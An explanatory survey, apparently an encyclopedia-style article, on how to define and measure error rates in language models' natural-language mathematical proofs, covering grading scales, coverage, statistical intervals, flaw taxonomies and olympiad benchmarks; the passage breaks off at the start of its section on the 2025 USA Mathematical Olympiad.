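# Error rates in unverified natural-language mathematical proofs from language models

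## What counts as a proof, an error and an error rate

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write mathematical proofs in the mix of ordinary sentences and symbols that mathematicians use. A wrong proof in this format looks like a correct one, so someone has to read it closely to tell whether it is valid. The error rate is roughly the share of these proofs that fail when competent people check them.

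In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had people with olympiad experience mark eleven models' attempts at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day contest for the country's strongest school students. The best model earned about 30% of the points, and most earned under 5%. On 14 October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems, announced that one system had solved nine problems out of ten. Models clearly improved a great deal in between, but neither figure is an error rate. The olympiad figure is a single model's share of the points, with partial credit, averaged over four tries. The research figure counts the problems on which several models working together satisfied expert referees. Turning these figures into error rates requires some definitions.

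### Proofs, lemmas and cases

A proof starts from definitions and established results and reaches its claim through a series of steps, each of which must follow from what came before. The claim usually covers infinitely many objects, such as all prime numbers or all triangles, so checking examples cannot prove it. Longer proofs are divided into parts. A lemma is an intermediate claim, with its own proof, that the main argument uses. A case analysis divides the objects into kinds that together cover all of them, such as even and odd numbers, and proves the claim for each kind separately.

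A gap is a step that the writer asserts without justifying it, though the step may well be true. A false lemma is an untrue intermediate claim on which the proof relies. One problem in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the report on the project's June 2026 round, asked for which probabilities p a weighted sum of biased coin tosses reaches its own average with probability at least p. A submitted solution handled a good part of the question correctly, but the rest relied on a comparison lemma to which the referees constructed an explicit counterexample, and all three recommended rejection. In a solution to a different problem, a referee found a summary of the strategy that was misleading and perhaps plainly false. The summary was not a false lemma, because no technical step used it, and the solution passed.

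Mathematicians deliberately leave steps out of prose proofs, writing "clearly" or "by a standard argument" and trusting the reader to fill in the rest, so whether an omission counts as a gap depends partly on the reader. In a formal proof, the author writes every inference in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a program checks them all. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) points out that this check establishes only the statement as encoded, given the definitions, imported results and axioms behind it.

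### A right answer from a wrong argument

An example problem is to find every prime p for which p² + 2 is also prime. The answer is p = 3, which gives 3² + 2 = 11.

A careless solver might calculate p² + 2 for p = 2, 5, 7, 11 and 13, get 6, 27, 51, 123 and 171, and notice that all of these are multiples of 3. The solver might then assume that the pattern continues and conclude that only p = 3 works. Both the assumption and the answer are correct, but the solver has given no reason why the pattern should continue. Some patterns like this break. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it is 1681, which is 41 × 41.

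Another solver argues that every prime other than 3 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, so p = 3m + 1 for some whole number m, and p² + 2 = 9m² + 6m + 3, a multiple of 3. The algebra is correct, but the lemma about remainders is false, since 2, 5 and 11 all leave remainder 2. The proof also needs the case p = 3m + 2, where p² + 2 = 9m² + 12m + 6, again a multiple of 3. Because p² + 2 is always larger than 3, it cannot be prime in either case, which completes the proof.

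A grader who checks only the final answer gives full marks to all three versions. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are scored this way because a program can compare two numbers instantly, while reading a proof takes an expert. Petrov and colleagues object that such tests do not penalize flawed reasoning at all. Their graders often saw models extend a pattern from small cases to all cases without proof, as the careless argument above does. A model can also reason correctly and then give the wrong answer. On one olympiad problem, the model QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers satisfy the conditions, then gave the single number 2 as its answer. Final-answer scoring also cannot be used for "prove that" problems, which have no final answer to compare.

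A correct final answer can come with an invalid proof. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), people judged the proofs that accompanied models' correct answers. Three leading models of that year, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3, had similar final-answer accuracy, but their proofs differed considerably in quality, and only 59.5% of o3's correct answers came with a valid proof. GPT-5.4 shows a similar pattern on the harder, research-level questions of *IMProofBench* (2025), whose results now include that model. It produced a complete solution in 49% of cases and scored 75% on final answers. The 75% covers only the 45 questions that have both parts, so the 26-point difference is a rough guide. Across those questions, answer scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human grades of the proofs, so they help predict the grades but leave most of the variation unexplained.

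*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work that found a gap of about 16 percentage points between the rates of correct answers and correct reasoning. In its own experiments, models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail.

Answer-matching is also used at research level. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a system that its developers ran on First Proof's October 2026 problems. A second language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers. The paper states that this grading compares statements and does not review proofs. Such scores therefore give no upper bound on the number of invalid proofs.

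### Three ways of grading

Olympiad graders score each solution from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme. For a 2025 problem about the digits of a large power, Petrov and colleagues gave one point for a formula for each digit, three for rewriting it in a form that can be bounded, two for the bound and one for finishing the argument. Two graders marked every solution independently. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues use schemes that also include deductions and score caps. In their example, a solution with a flawed lemma can earn at most 5 points, and a solution loses one point for a minor gap.

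Partial credit separates a good attempt from a hopeless one, but an average of such scores is a poor measure of how many proofs are wrong. In the results of Petrov and colleagues, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.3 points over four attempts at the geometry problem. Three perfect proofs and one worthless one would produce that average, with an error rate of 25%. The average would be the same if one proof earned 6 points and the other three earned 5, but the error rate would be 100%.

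A valid-or-invalid scale gives an error rate directly, provided the cutoff is stated. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a study of models as graders, counts only 7-point proofs as correct in its main results. When it also accepts 6-point proofs, the measured accuracy of most of the graders changes, because the borderline proofs now count as correct. Ma and colleagues describe a proof of this kind, a solution to a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. An expert gave it 6 of 7 points, but a yes-or-no grader gave it zero after finding an incorrect inequality and a false auxiliary claim. Ma and colleagues take this as an argument for fine-grained scores. That is reasonable for training or ranking models, since the zero discards nearly everything known about the solution. But the zero is more useful to someone who wants to build on the result,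 because a proof with a false claim needs repair before use.

Other scales also require choosing the lowest score that counts as correct. *QEDBench* (2026), which covers university-level mathematics, uses six values from 0 to 1, with an extra step at 0.9. First Proof's October round used a scale from −1 to 1 and counted submissions scoring 0.5 or higher as correct.

For research problems the natural model is the refereeing of a mathematical journal. In the June round Abouzaid and colleagues had two or three specialists read each anonymous solution and choose among four verdicts:

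- essentially flawless, where any remaining disagreement is about style;
- minor revisions, for a few errors that the writer can readily correct;
- major revisions, for a flaw in carrying out the strategy that would take significant work to address;
- reject, for a strategy that nobody can clearly salvage.

The first two verdicts count as a pass. When some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the editors told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a mathematician from the field to make the repair without anyone checking it afterwards. The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution could not fall below minor revisions, however badly it was written or sourced. So "minor revisions" covers both a sound proof that fails to credit earlier work and a proof with a small mathematical error. The October round separated these cases by scoring correctness,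 exposition and attribution individually, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page.

Research mathematicians fairly often count a proof as correct if it is publishable after minor revisions. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026), a report on how Google's Aletheia system did on the FirstProof project's February problems, uses this standard. It is sensible, since published human papers contain small errors too. But it will usually give a lower error rate than grading the same proofs as strictly valid or invalid, so error rates on research problems and olympiad problems cannot be compared without checking how nearly correct proofs were graded.

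### The denominator

Once a grading scale and a cutoff for validity are set, the error rate is the share of submitted proofs that are invalid. Coverage is the number of proofs submitted divided by the number of problems posed. The share of problems solved is coverage × (1 − error rate).

Suppose two systems are given the same ten problems. System A submits proofs for all ten, and seven are valid. System B submits proofs for five, and three are valid.

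| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs submitted | 10 | 5 |
| Valid | 7 | 3 |
| Invalid | 3 | 2 |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Error rate (invalid ÷ submitted) | 30% | 40% |
| Problems solved (valid ÷ posed) | 70% | 30% |
| Invalid proofs per problem posed | 30% | 20% |

A has a lower error rate than B, which matters to a reader deciding whether to believe a single proof. A also solves a much larger share of the problems, which matters more to someone with ten problems to settle. But B produces two wrong proofs and A produces three, so B is better for an editor who has to referee everything that arrives and for whom each wrong proof is wasted work.

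The comparison of 30% with 40% is also weak because B chose its own five problems. On those same five, A may have written anywhere from two to five valid proofs, so its error rate there could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. B's 40% is worse than it looks if it picked the easy problems, but B might be the more reliable of the two if it happened to pick the hard ones.

Real systems have since produced exactly these numbers. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, submitted solutions to all ten problems, and referees judged seven correct. Siege, a system from Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit on five problems and got three right, according to the scores that *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reproduces from the organizers' report. That round's rules ranked a wrong proof below no proof, so declining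 to submit was reasonable. Some other evaluations don't make this distinction. *QEDBench* gives a zero when a model returns no usable proof after repeated tries, the same score it gives a worthless proof, so its averages mix coverage with validity.

A proof can also be missing for technical reasons. In the June round, a technical fault stopped ProofCouncil, one of the four systems, from producing anything for Problem 6, which left 39 solutions to grade instead of 40. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put ProofCouncil's result at "six or seven out of 10". First Proof later wrote that the system had gained two problems to reach nine in October, which implies seven in June. That makes seven of ten problems, or seven of the nine proofs it submitted. Perhaps a buyer of the system should count the fault as a mathematical failure, but it isn't evidence about the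 validity of the proofs.

Pooling several systems changes the apparent success rate more drastically. First Proof reports that each of the ten October problems was solved by at least one of the five systems. Individually, the systems solved 7, 9, 4, 3 and 0 problems, so 23 of the 50 possible submissions were correct proofs. A mathematician with all the submissions would have a correct proof for every problem but would still need a referee to identify the correct ones.

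### One attempt or the best of many

The same difficulty arises when a single model attempts a problem many times. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being valid, independently of the others. The chance of at least one valid proof among 16 attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or about 99.7%, but the error rate of the individual proofs is still 70%. The high chance of success helps only a reader who can recognize a valid proof, because on average about 11 of the 16 attempts will be wrong.

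In practice, selection falls somewhere in between. Ma and colleagues generated 16 candidate proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025 contests and had a model-based grader choose one. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points out of 7, which by their calculation closed 78% of the gap to a human who always picks the best candidate. The selector is good, but its chosen proofs still average well below full marks.

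When people choose which of a system's solutions to count, the score partly reflects their skill. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* notes that the rules of the February round did not seem to forbid having an expert pick the best of several attempts, which could give a huge advantage that has little to do with the AI's ability. The Aletheia team let no one alter the generated solutions, but it ran two versions of the system and named one preferred solution per problem, a choice it admits drew on its own expertise.

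A harness is software that calls one or more models many times to draft, criticize and revise a proof, then returns a single result. When its main model gets stuck, the harness ProofCouncil can consult what Scientific American describes as a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini. In the October round, ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra, its main base model, solved seven on its own for $36. To an outside observer, both made one attempt per problem. The drafts a harness discards do not count toward its error rate, and they should not, because nobody is asked to believe them. But the resulting error rate measures the harness, including its internal checking, rather than the reliability of the underlying model's deductions.

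### Errors per step

It is natural to ask how often a model goes wrong in a single step. If a proof has n steps, and each is wrong with probability e independently of the rest, then the whole proof is sound with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each step in a 100-step proof has a 1% chance of error, about 37% of such proofs are sound. At 0.1%, about 90% are. By the same formula, if 30% of 100-step proofs fail, the error rate per step is about 0.36%. So a model can get more than 99% of steps right and still write proofs that fail most of the time, and a small drop in the error rate per step can greatly increase the share of sound proofs.

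The formula is useful for intuition but gives poor predictions, because errors are not independent. Suppose a model makes an average of one error per 100-step proof, which is an error rate of 1% per step. If the errors are scattered at random, about 63% of its proofs contain at least one. If they come ten at a time in every tenth proof, only 10% do.

There is good reason to expect errors to cluster, because steps differ greatly in difficulty and most of a proof is routine. The referees in the June round repeatedly noticed solutions that treated the routine parts in great detail but gave little justification for the hardest step, sometimes just appealing to "standard arguments". The soundness of such a proof depends on one or two steps, however accurate the rest are on average. One error can also affect later steps. If a lemma is false, every later step that uses it is unsupported, even if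 the reasoning from the lemma is valid. Other errors are harmless, like the misleading summary that no step relied on.

Prose proofs don't come divided into steps, and one writer may spend half a page on an argument that another gives in a single line. Many graders, including those of Petrov and colleagues, also recorded only the first failure in each solution. Anyone who quotes an error rate per step should say who divided the proof into steps and whether the grader kept reading after the first mistake. The error rate per submission avoids both problems.

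### How little ten problems settle

Expert reading is expensive, so the samples are small. Suppose a system gets 7 of 10 proofs right. What success rates are compatible with that? A common answer is the Wilson interval, which for an observed share p in n trials runs between the two values of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a confidence level of 95%. With p = 0.7 and n = 10 the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. Put as an error rate, the system might be wrong in one proof out of nine or in three out of five. System B, with its 3 of 5, gets an interval from 23% to 88%, which contains nearly all of A's. It would take 70 valid proofs out of 100 to narrow the range to between 60% and 78%.

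In October, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, but this is weaker evidence of a real difference than it might seem. In the arrangement most favourable to ProofCouncil, it solved everything that Astra solved and two more. The whole difference then rests on those two problems. If each was equally likely to favour either system, both would favour the same one half the time. There may be other grounds for thinking that a harness helps, such as the similar lead in June, but the October scores alone cannot show it.

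Repeated attempts at the same problem add less information than the same number of attempts at different problems. Petrov and colleagues collected 24 proofs from each model, four for each of six problems, but a model often tried the same wrong strategy all four times, so the number of independent observations was closer to six. Their statistical test could separate the leading four models from most of the others but could not rank those four.

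The interval also assumes that the problems were drawn at random from the kind one cares about, but research benchmarks are not chosen that way. Before the June round, Abouzaid and colleagues had problem authors try their candidates on several models, and they dropped two, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and one because a model's search found a reference that nearly answered it. None of those models had solved any of the ten remaining problems. This is a fair way to build a hard test, but the resulting error rate probably overstates how often the same system would go wrong on the everyday lemmas a working mathematician might give it, and no formula for sampling error corrects for that bias.

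## The kinds of flaw found in model-written proofs

Some flaws in model-written proofs are easier to repair than others. Filling in a forgotten case may take only an afternoon, whereas a proof of the wrong theorem usually can't be repaired. Several research groups have sorted these flaws into categories and counted them, but their categories only partly overlap, so the counts mean little unless the reader understands each flaw.

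### False claims, leaps and hidden assumptions

A false lemma is the easiest flaw to demonstrate, because a single counterexample refutes it. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a test of olympiad combinatorics, includes an example. Given 100 different pairs of nonnegative integers, the problem is to find the largest possible number of couples among them, (a, b) and (c, d), that satisfy |ad − bc| = 1. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated each pair as a point and joined two points by a line whenever they satisfy the equation. It then wrote that the resulting network is well known to contain no closed loops. The rest of its reasoning is valid. A network of 100 points without loops has at most 99 lines, so the model answered 99. But the lemma is false, because any two of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfy the equation, so these three points form a loop. The correct maximum is 197.

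An unjustified leap is harder to refute, because the claim may be true. GPT-5.5's solution to a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad required a set of cells on an n × n board, no two of them adjacent, whose removal leaves the other cells connected and free of loops. GPT-5.5 claimed that a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" produces such a set. Suitable sets do exist for every n, but the solution neither fully specified one nor showed that it works.

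Reversing a sign or a condition breaks a rule that the reader already knows. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of concluding from a < b and c < d that a − c < b − d. With a = 1, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 5, this would give 0 < −3. Reversing a condition means using a true theorem backwards. For example, if an infinite sum converges, its terms shrink to zero. The converse is false, because the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … shrink to zero but the sum grows without limit.

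An unstated extra assumption is a condition that the proof needs but the problem does not provide. A writer might differentiate a function that the problem only describes as continuous, or treat √x as differentiable on all of [0, 1], although it has no derivative at 0. Such a proof often still proves the theorem for the narrower class of objects that meet the assumption.

Models sometimes cite sources that do not exist, or real theorems that do not apply. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes both errors on problems from First Proof's first round. According to the mathematician who set a topology question, models attributed nonexistent lemmas to work by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and at least one attempt seemed to make up a paper. On a question in representation theory, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model,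 cited a real integral formula but ignored an added "twist" that was the whole point of the question. A misapplied theorem is harder to catch than an invented one because a reader who looks up the reference will find that it exists.

DeepSeek's claim about loops also misuses a known result, so a single sentence can have two kinds of flaw. The solution identified its network with both the Stern–Brocot tree, which has no loops, and the Farey graph, which is full of triangles.

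### Flaws in the plan of a proof

Other flaws come from how the steps fit together. The simplest is an omitted case. Guo and colleagues describe a proof that divides functions into those that are always positive, always zero and always negative. Each of the three arguments may be sound, but the proof omits every function that changes sign.

Generalization from small examples, like the careless solver's argument about p² + 2, leaves out almost all the cases. Induction is the legitimate way to get from small cases to all cases, by proving a claim for the smallest case and then showing that each case implies the next. But a faulty induction can also leave out cases. Consider the false claim that a network is connected if every point has at least one line. It holds for two points, and someone might argue that it holds for every larger number because adding a point with at least one line to a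 connected network keeps it connected. Four points joined in two separate pairs are a counterexample. Removing any point leaves its partner with no line, so this network can't be built by adding a point to a smaller network that meets the condition. The induction is faulty because it covers only networks that can be built that way.

A circular argument assumes what it sets out to prove. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to show that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Its proof started from the fact that a straight line is the shortest path between two points and concluded that the detour through the third corner must be longer. The shortest-path fact is often derived from the triangle inequality. Every statement in the proof is true, so circularity differs from the use of a false lemma. Whether the proof is circular depends on what the reader accepts as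 known.

A model may give a valid proof of a statement that differs from the one it was asked to prove. One First Proof question asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution, and it ruled out trivial answers. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee report that a model offered the Metropolis–Hastings method, a textbook recipe that uses the target distribution to set the rules of the process, which the question forbade. In some attempts the model also replaced the polynomials in the question with a related family without saying so.

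Sometimes a model gets each part of a proof right but doesn't show that the parts fit together. In a First Proof question about smoothing a surface with corners, the model correctly smoothed the surface near each corner but never checked that the smoothings agree where they overlap. Abouzaid, who set the question, said that such a proof is especially treacherous because it looks complete.

### Which flaws are fatal

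For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. They call an error fatal if it invalidates the overall chain of reasoning, and recoverable if a minor correction or added justification fixes it, as with a slip in notation. The experts had to read every proof to the end, because models often make a small error before a more serious one, and recording only the first would overstate how common trivial errors are.

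A solution by the model Kimi-K2.6, which Zhang and colleagues print in full, shows why this is sensible. In the problem, one may place L-shaped groups of three stones on an n × n board and clear any full row or column. The task is to find every n for which the board can become empty again, and the answer is the multiples of 3. To rule out other values of n, Kimi colored the columns with three colors in rotation, let N₀, N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of stones on each color, and claimed that every placement raises N₀ − N₁, N₁ − N₂ and N₂ − N₀ by exactly 1. That is impossible, since the three differences always add up to zero. The error is easy to repair because the claim holds modulo 3.

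The fatal errors come later, and a reader who stopped at the first error would have reported only a false lemma. The solution states that clearing a row leaves the differences unchanged, but a few lines later it states that clearing a row changes all of them. It finally asserts, without deriving it, that the equations force n to be a multiple of 3. The solution earned 1 point out of 7. Zhang and colleagues comment that the argument becomes informal near the end, which suggests a leap.

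The same type of flaw can be fatal in one proof and repairable in another. A forgotten case may need only a one-line check, or it may contain the main difficulty of the problem. A false lemma may have a weaker, true version that is enough for the proof, and an invented citation may be given for a fact that a real paper proves. But circular arguments and generalizations from small examples are nearly always fatal, because removing the flawed step leaves nothing to support the conclusion.

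GPT-5.5's zig-zag pattern is a borderline case. A model grader gave the solution 6 out of 7, the score the marking scheme allows when there is a gap in justifying the final construction. The benchmark also required an explicit construction that a program could check, and GPT-5.5's attempt failed, so the combined score fell to 1. The marking scheme gives only one point for the rest of the argument, so anyone who wanted to use the result would still have most of the work to do.

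### Counting flaws in olympiad combinatorics

Zhang and colleagues collected four solutions to each of 100 olympiad combinatorics problems from each of ten models, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models such as Gemma-4-31B-IT. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the solutions, including its own, at 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Of the 4,000 solutions, 2,945 scored below 7. If only 7 points counts as valid and an unreadable answer counts as a failure, the error rate was 43.5% for GPT-5.5 and 90.8% for Gemma-4-31B-IT.

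Each failed solution received one main label:

| Main flaw | Share of failures | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing core mechanism | 41.2% | 1,213 |
| Wrong mathematical target | 20.0% | 588 |
| Unreadable or ungraded | 11.0% | 324 |
| False lemma | 9.8% | 290 |
| Faulty induction | 6.9% | 202 |
| Unjustified leap | 4.9% | 144 |
| Omitted case | 3.9% | 114 |
| Any other mathematical flaw | 2.4% | 70 |

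"Missing core mechanism" means that the solution never finds the central idea, such as a quantity that stays constant throughout a game. Because the flaw is an omission, a reader often cannot point to a wrong line. "Wrong mathematical target" covers both altered statements and any solution with an incorrect final value. DeepSeek's answer of 99 would fit there just as well as under false lemmas.

The unreadable or unscored solutions (11%) provide little information about mathematical errors. Of these 324 solutions, 187 came from one model, SU-01, which often failed to follow the required format. Excluding the unreadable and unscored solutions, missing mechanisms account for 46% of the failures and wrong targets for 22%.

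The paper does not say whether people or a model assigned the labels. The labels classify the grader's written critiques, so any misreading by the grader carried over into the labels. People audited 50 of the grades, accepting 45, calling 4 debatable and rejecting 1. This supports the grades reasonably well, but the audit did not cover the labels.

Giving each solution only one label also hides flaws. Among 400 solutions from each model, a false lemma was the main flaw in 23 from GPT-5.5, 43 from Kimi-K2.6 and 19 from Gemma. Gemma is by far the weakest of the three, and its count is probably lowest because many of its 180 solutions without a central idea also contained false lemmas but were labeled for the larger failure.

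The computer-checked constructions provide some evidence that does not depend on a grader's judgment. On the 50 problems that required one, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K2.6 each produced a valid object 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that when a highly graded proof came with a failed construction, the proof often contained only a claim that the object exists or a description too vague to build it from. But a failed construction does not always mean the proof is flawed. In one case GPT-5.5 wrote a complete proof that a tiling exists and is unique, then failed to supply the particular tiling that the test required.

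### Ten error types and two judges

Guo and colleagues assembled the RFMDataset, which has 52 proof problems at middle-school level, 88 at high-school level and 60 at undergraduate level. They collected one proof per problem from each of ten models, most of them from the first half of 2025. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the proofs and could give each failed one several labels, chosen from ten error types and "others". The best of the ten models, a slightly later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 59.5% of the 200 problems right.

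To test the judge, the research team marked 240 proofs as right or wrong and compared their verdicts with the judge's. The Matthews correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical verdicts and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88. This is strong agreement about which proofs fail, but the comparison covered only overall verdicts, so it does not show that the judge identified the right flaws.

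On average across the models, the judge found an incomplete proof in 54% of the failures, a violation of logic or algebra in 44%, a vague argument in 32% and a hidden assumption in 28%. It found generalization from examples in 7%, circular reasoning in 5% and faulty division into cases in 1%. All the shares add up to about 200%, so a failed proof received about two labels on average.

The team then repeated the exercise with GPT-5 as the judge and concluded that the two distributions of error types were highly consistent. The same four types lead both lists, but their shares differ considerably. Hidden assumptions rose from 28% to 65% and vague arguments from 32% to 64%, while violations of logic rose only from 44% to 48%. GPT-5 evidently applied a stricter standard for how much a writer may leave unsaid. Violations of logic depend less on the judge's standards, because whether a step breaks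 a rule of algebra has a definite answer.

The choice of judge also changes a finding about individual models. The Gemini judge flagged a vague argument in only 5% of the failed proofs by the same version of Gemini. Guo and colleagues suggest that a low rate of such errors may help explain why the Gemini models did so well. With GPT-5 as judge, the figure was 66%. A model may well rate prose like its own as clear, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because the figure for Qwen3, an unrelated model, also rose from 19% with the Gemini judge to 73% with the GPT-5 judge.

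The label "incomplete proof" needs similar caution because the team noticed that its judge was often too strict. In one example, the judge marked a proof incomplete only because it used a legitimate theorem that the problem had not mentioned.

Telling models to avoid the common flaws helped little. When the researchers told three of the models to check each step, avoid vague arguments and prove any nontrivial theorem they used, the largest improvement was from 24.5% to 29% of problems solved. DeepSeek-R1 went from 37% to 37.5%.

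### Unsupported premises in research problems

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built their taxonomy from comments by the mathematicians who set First Proof's ten original questions. It has four modes:

- citation fabrication, where the model invents a source or a result;
- premise smuggling, where it asserts a nontrivial claim as background knowledge, with no proof or reference;
- silent reformulation, where it solves a related, easier problem;
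- local-to-global gaps, where it never checks that sound pieces fit together.

Premise smuggling is defined by how a claim is presented, so it can overlap with false lemmas, leaps and hidden assumptions. The standard example comes from a question about whether shifting a certain random field changes which events have probability zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated that the field was equivalent in this respect to a much simpler one and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The claim is false in three dimensions, and the model's wrong answer followed correctly from it.

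To see how common these flaws are, the researchers generated eight proofs with Flash on three of the questions. A manual audit found a smuggled premise in every proof and no confirmed case of an invented citation. If this pattern held generally, the popular remedy of retrieval, which lets a model look up real papers, would not address the more common flaw. Retrieval may stop a model from inventing references, but it does nothing about claims made without a reference.

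A simple detection tool found smuggled premises in four of the eight proofs that had them. It searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asked another model whether the accompanying claim needed support. It flagged five claims, all correctly. The other four proofs used no such phrases and applied a theorem or formula where it does not hold.

The researchers warn that eight proofs are too few for general claims and that Flash is not one of the stronger models that First Proof tested. A single reader did the audit, with no second opinion. First Proof's comments show more invented citations among those stronger models, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether the difference comes from the models or from the choice of questions. Their citation check was also lenient. It counted a reference as verified if an author's surname matched, and in one case it accepted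 a paper on gravitational waves as a match for a work on number theory. The check confirmed no invented citations, but this is weak evidence that there were none.

### Errors in proofs of Euclid

Flaws are much rarer in elementary material. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked models to prove each of the 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* using only the definitions, postulates and propositions available at that point in the book. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the whole set three times, and experts confirmed errors in 26 of its 1,395 proofs (1.9%).

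The experts looked only at errors that another AI system had flagged. That system could flag a proof only for a missing case, a citation of a later proposition, an unsupported assertion, a circular or empty citation, or an inference that does not follow. A separate check looked for contradictions in the geometry, such as a point placed inside a circle in one step and outside it in another. Borderline cases counted as correct. The system flagged 29 proofs, and two mathematically trained members of the research team rejected three of the flags. All three were for a missing case, and they arose because the standard human proof covers cubes as well as squares, although the proposition is only about squares.

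The figure of 26 is best read as a minimum. The experts reread only 18 of the proofs that the system had passed, and all 18 took a different route from Euclid's. They found no errors, but the Wilson interval for zero errors in 18 proofs extends to an error rate of about 18%. The true rate is probably far lower, because the theorems are famous and their proofs were very likely in the models' training data, but the sample cannot establish that.

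The errors were mostly accidents rather than fixed misconceptions. No proposition failed in all three runs. Errors tended to occur on propositions with long human proofs, which averaged 755 words, compared with 153 words for propositions where the model cited exactly the same results as the human proof. When given a description of the error, the model wrote a new proof that passed the automated check in all 26 cases. The same procedure flagged no errors in one run each of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, though experts did not review those proofs.

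### How far the taxonomies agree

The four studies line up roughly as follows. The two percentages for Guo and colleagues come from the Gemini judge and the GPT-5 judge.

| Flaw | Zhang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Banerjee and Bhattacharjee | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted case | 3.9% | 1% / 4% | – | missing case |
| False lemma | 9.8% | – | premise smuggling | invalid inference |
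| Unjustified leap | 4.9% | vague argument, 32% / 64% | premise smuggling | unsupported assertion |
| Faulty induction | 6.9% | – | – | – |
| Circular argument | – | 5% / 3% | – | circular or empty citation |
| Small examples | – | 7% / 16% | – | – |
| Reversed sign or condition | – | logic violation, 44% / 48% | – | invalid inference |
| Altered statement | wrong target, 20.0% | 3% / 11% | silent reformulation | – |
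| Extra assumption | – | 28% / 65% | premise smuggling | – |
| Invented or misused citation | – | – | citation fabrication | citing a later result |
| Missing idea or part | 41.2% | incomplete proof, 54% / 74% | – | – |

A dash means only that the study has no separate category for that flaw. The proofs that Guo and colleagues collected surely include faulty inductions, but the judge had to put them in another category, such as incomplete proof. All four studies have a category that covers unsupported claims, and three have one that covers altered statements.

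Much of the disagreement over how common each type of flaw is comes from the labeling rules. Unjustified leaps look rare in *ComBench* and vague arguments look common in the RFMDataset partly because *ComBench* allows only one label per proof. A proof that lacks the central idea usually also contains an unjustified leap, but *ComBench* labels it only as lacking the idea. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) examines proofs about route-finding algorithms and counts several errors per proof. It found that unsupported inference was the most frequent error when models worked without outside help. Supplying lemmas chosen by human researchers sharply reduced these logical errors.

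The kinds of flaw found also depend on the problems. When a contest question asks for a maximum, the solver can reach the wrong number, which *ComBench* counts as a wrong target. The RFMDataset consists of statements to prove, so the conclusion is already given. Models also had little occasion to invent references on problems that require only school mathematics, whereas answering a research question almost always requires citations.

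The labelers are often models too, which makes the categories unstable. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a study of models as evaluators, a single model read descriptions of defects and created the categories as it went. The paper notes that repeating the procedure could give slightly different labels and counts. One of its categories for misread problems is replacing the stated conditions with made-up ones, which other schemes might count as an altered statement or an extra assumption.

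Automatic labelling can mark sound steps as flawed. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean, without human annotators, to label the steps of 10,634 prose proofs. When Claude Opus 5 audited 30 steps that the system had classified as mathematical errors, it judged 13 of them sound. Most of these 13 were steps whose translation into Lean had failed for technical reasons.

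## Error rates on olympiad problems

Olympiads are well suited to tracking error rates over time, because each contest brings new problems and graders have long practice in marking proofs. Most published results are totals of points, but a total still puts limits on the error rate. Suppose that only 7 out of 7 counts as a valid proof. An invalid proof then loses at least one point and at most seven. If a model earns a share S of all the points, its error rate must lie between

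1 − S and 7 × (1 − S)

with a ceiling of 100%. A model with 98% of the points has an error rate between 2% and 14%. A model with 25% of the points has an error rate of at least 75%, and possibly 100%.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues gave models the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release. In the prompt, they told each model that human judges would grade its solution, asked for every step of the proof, and warned that skipping important steps would lower the grade.

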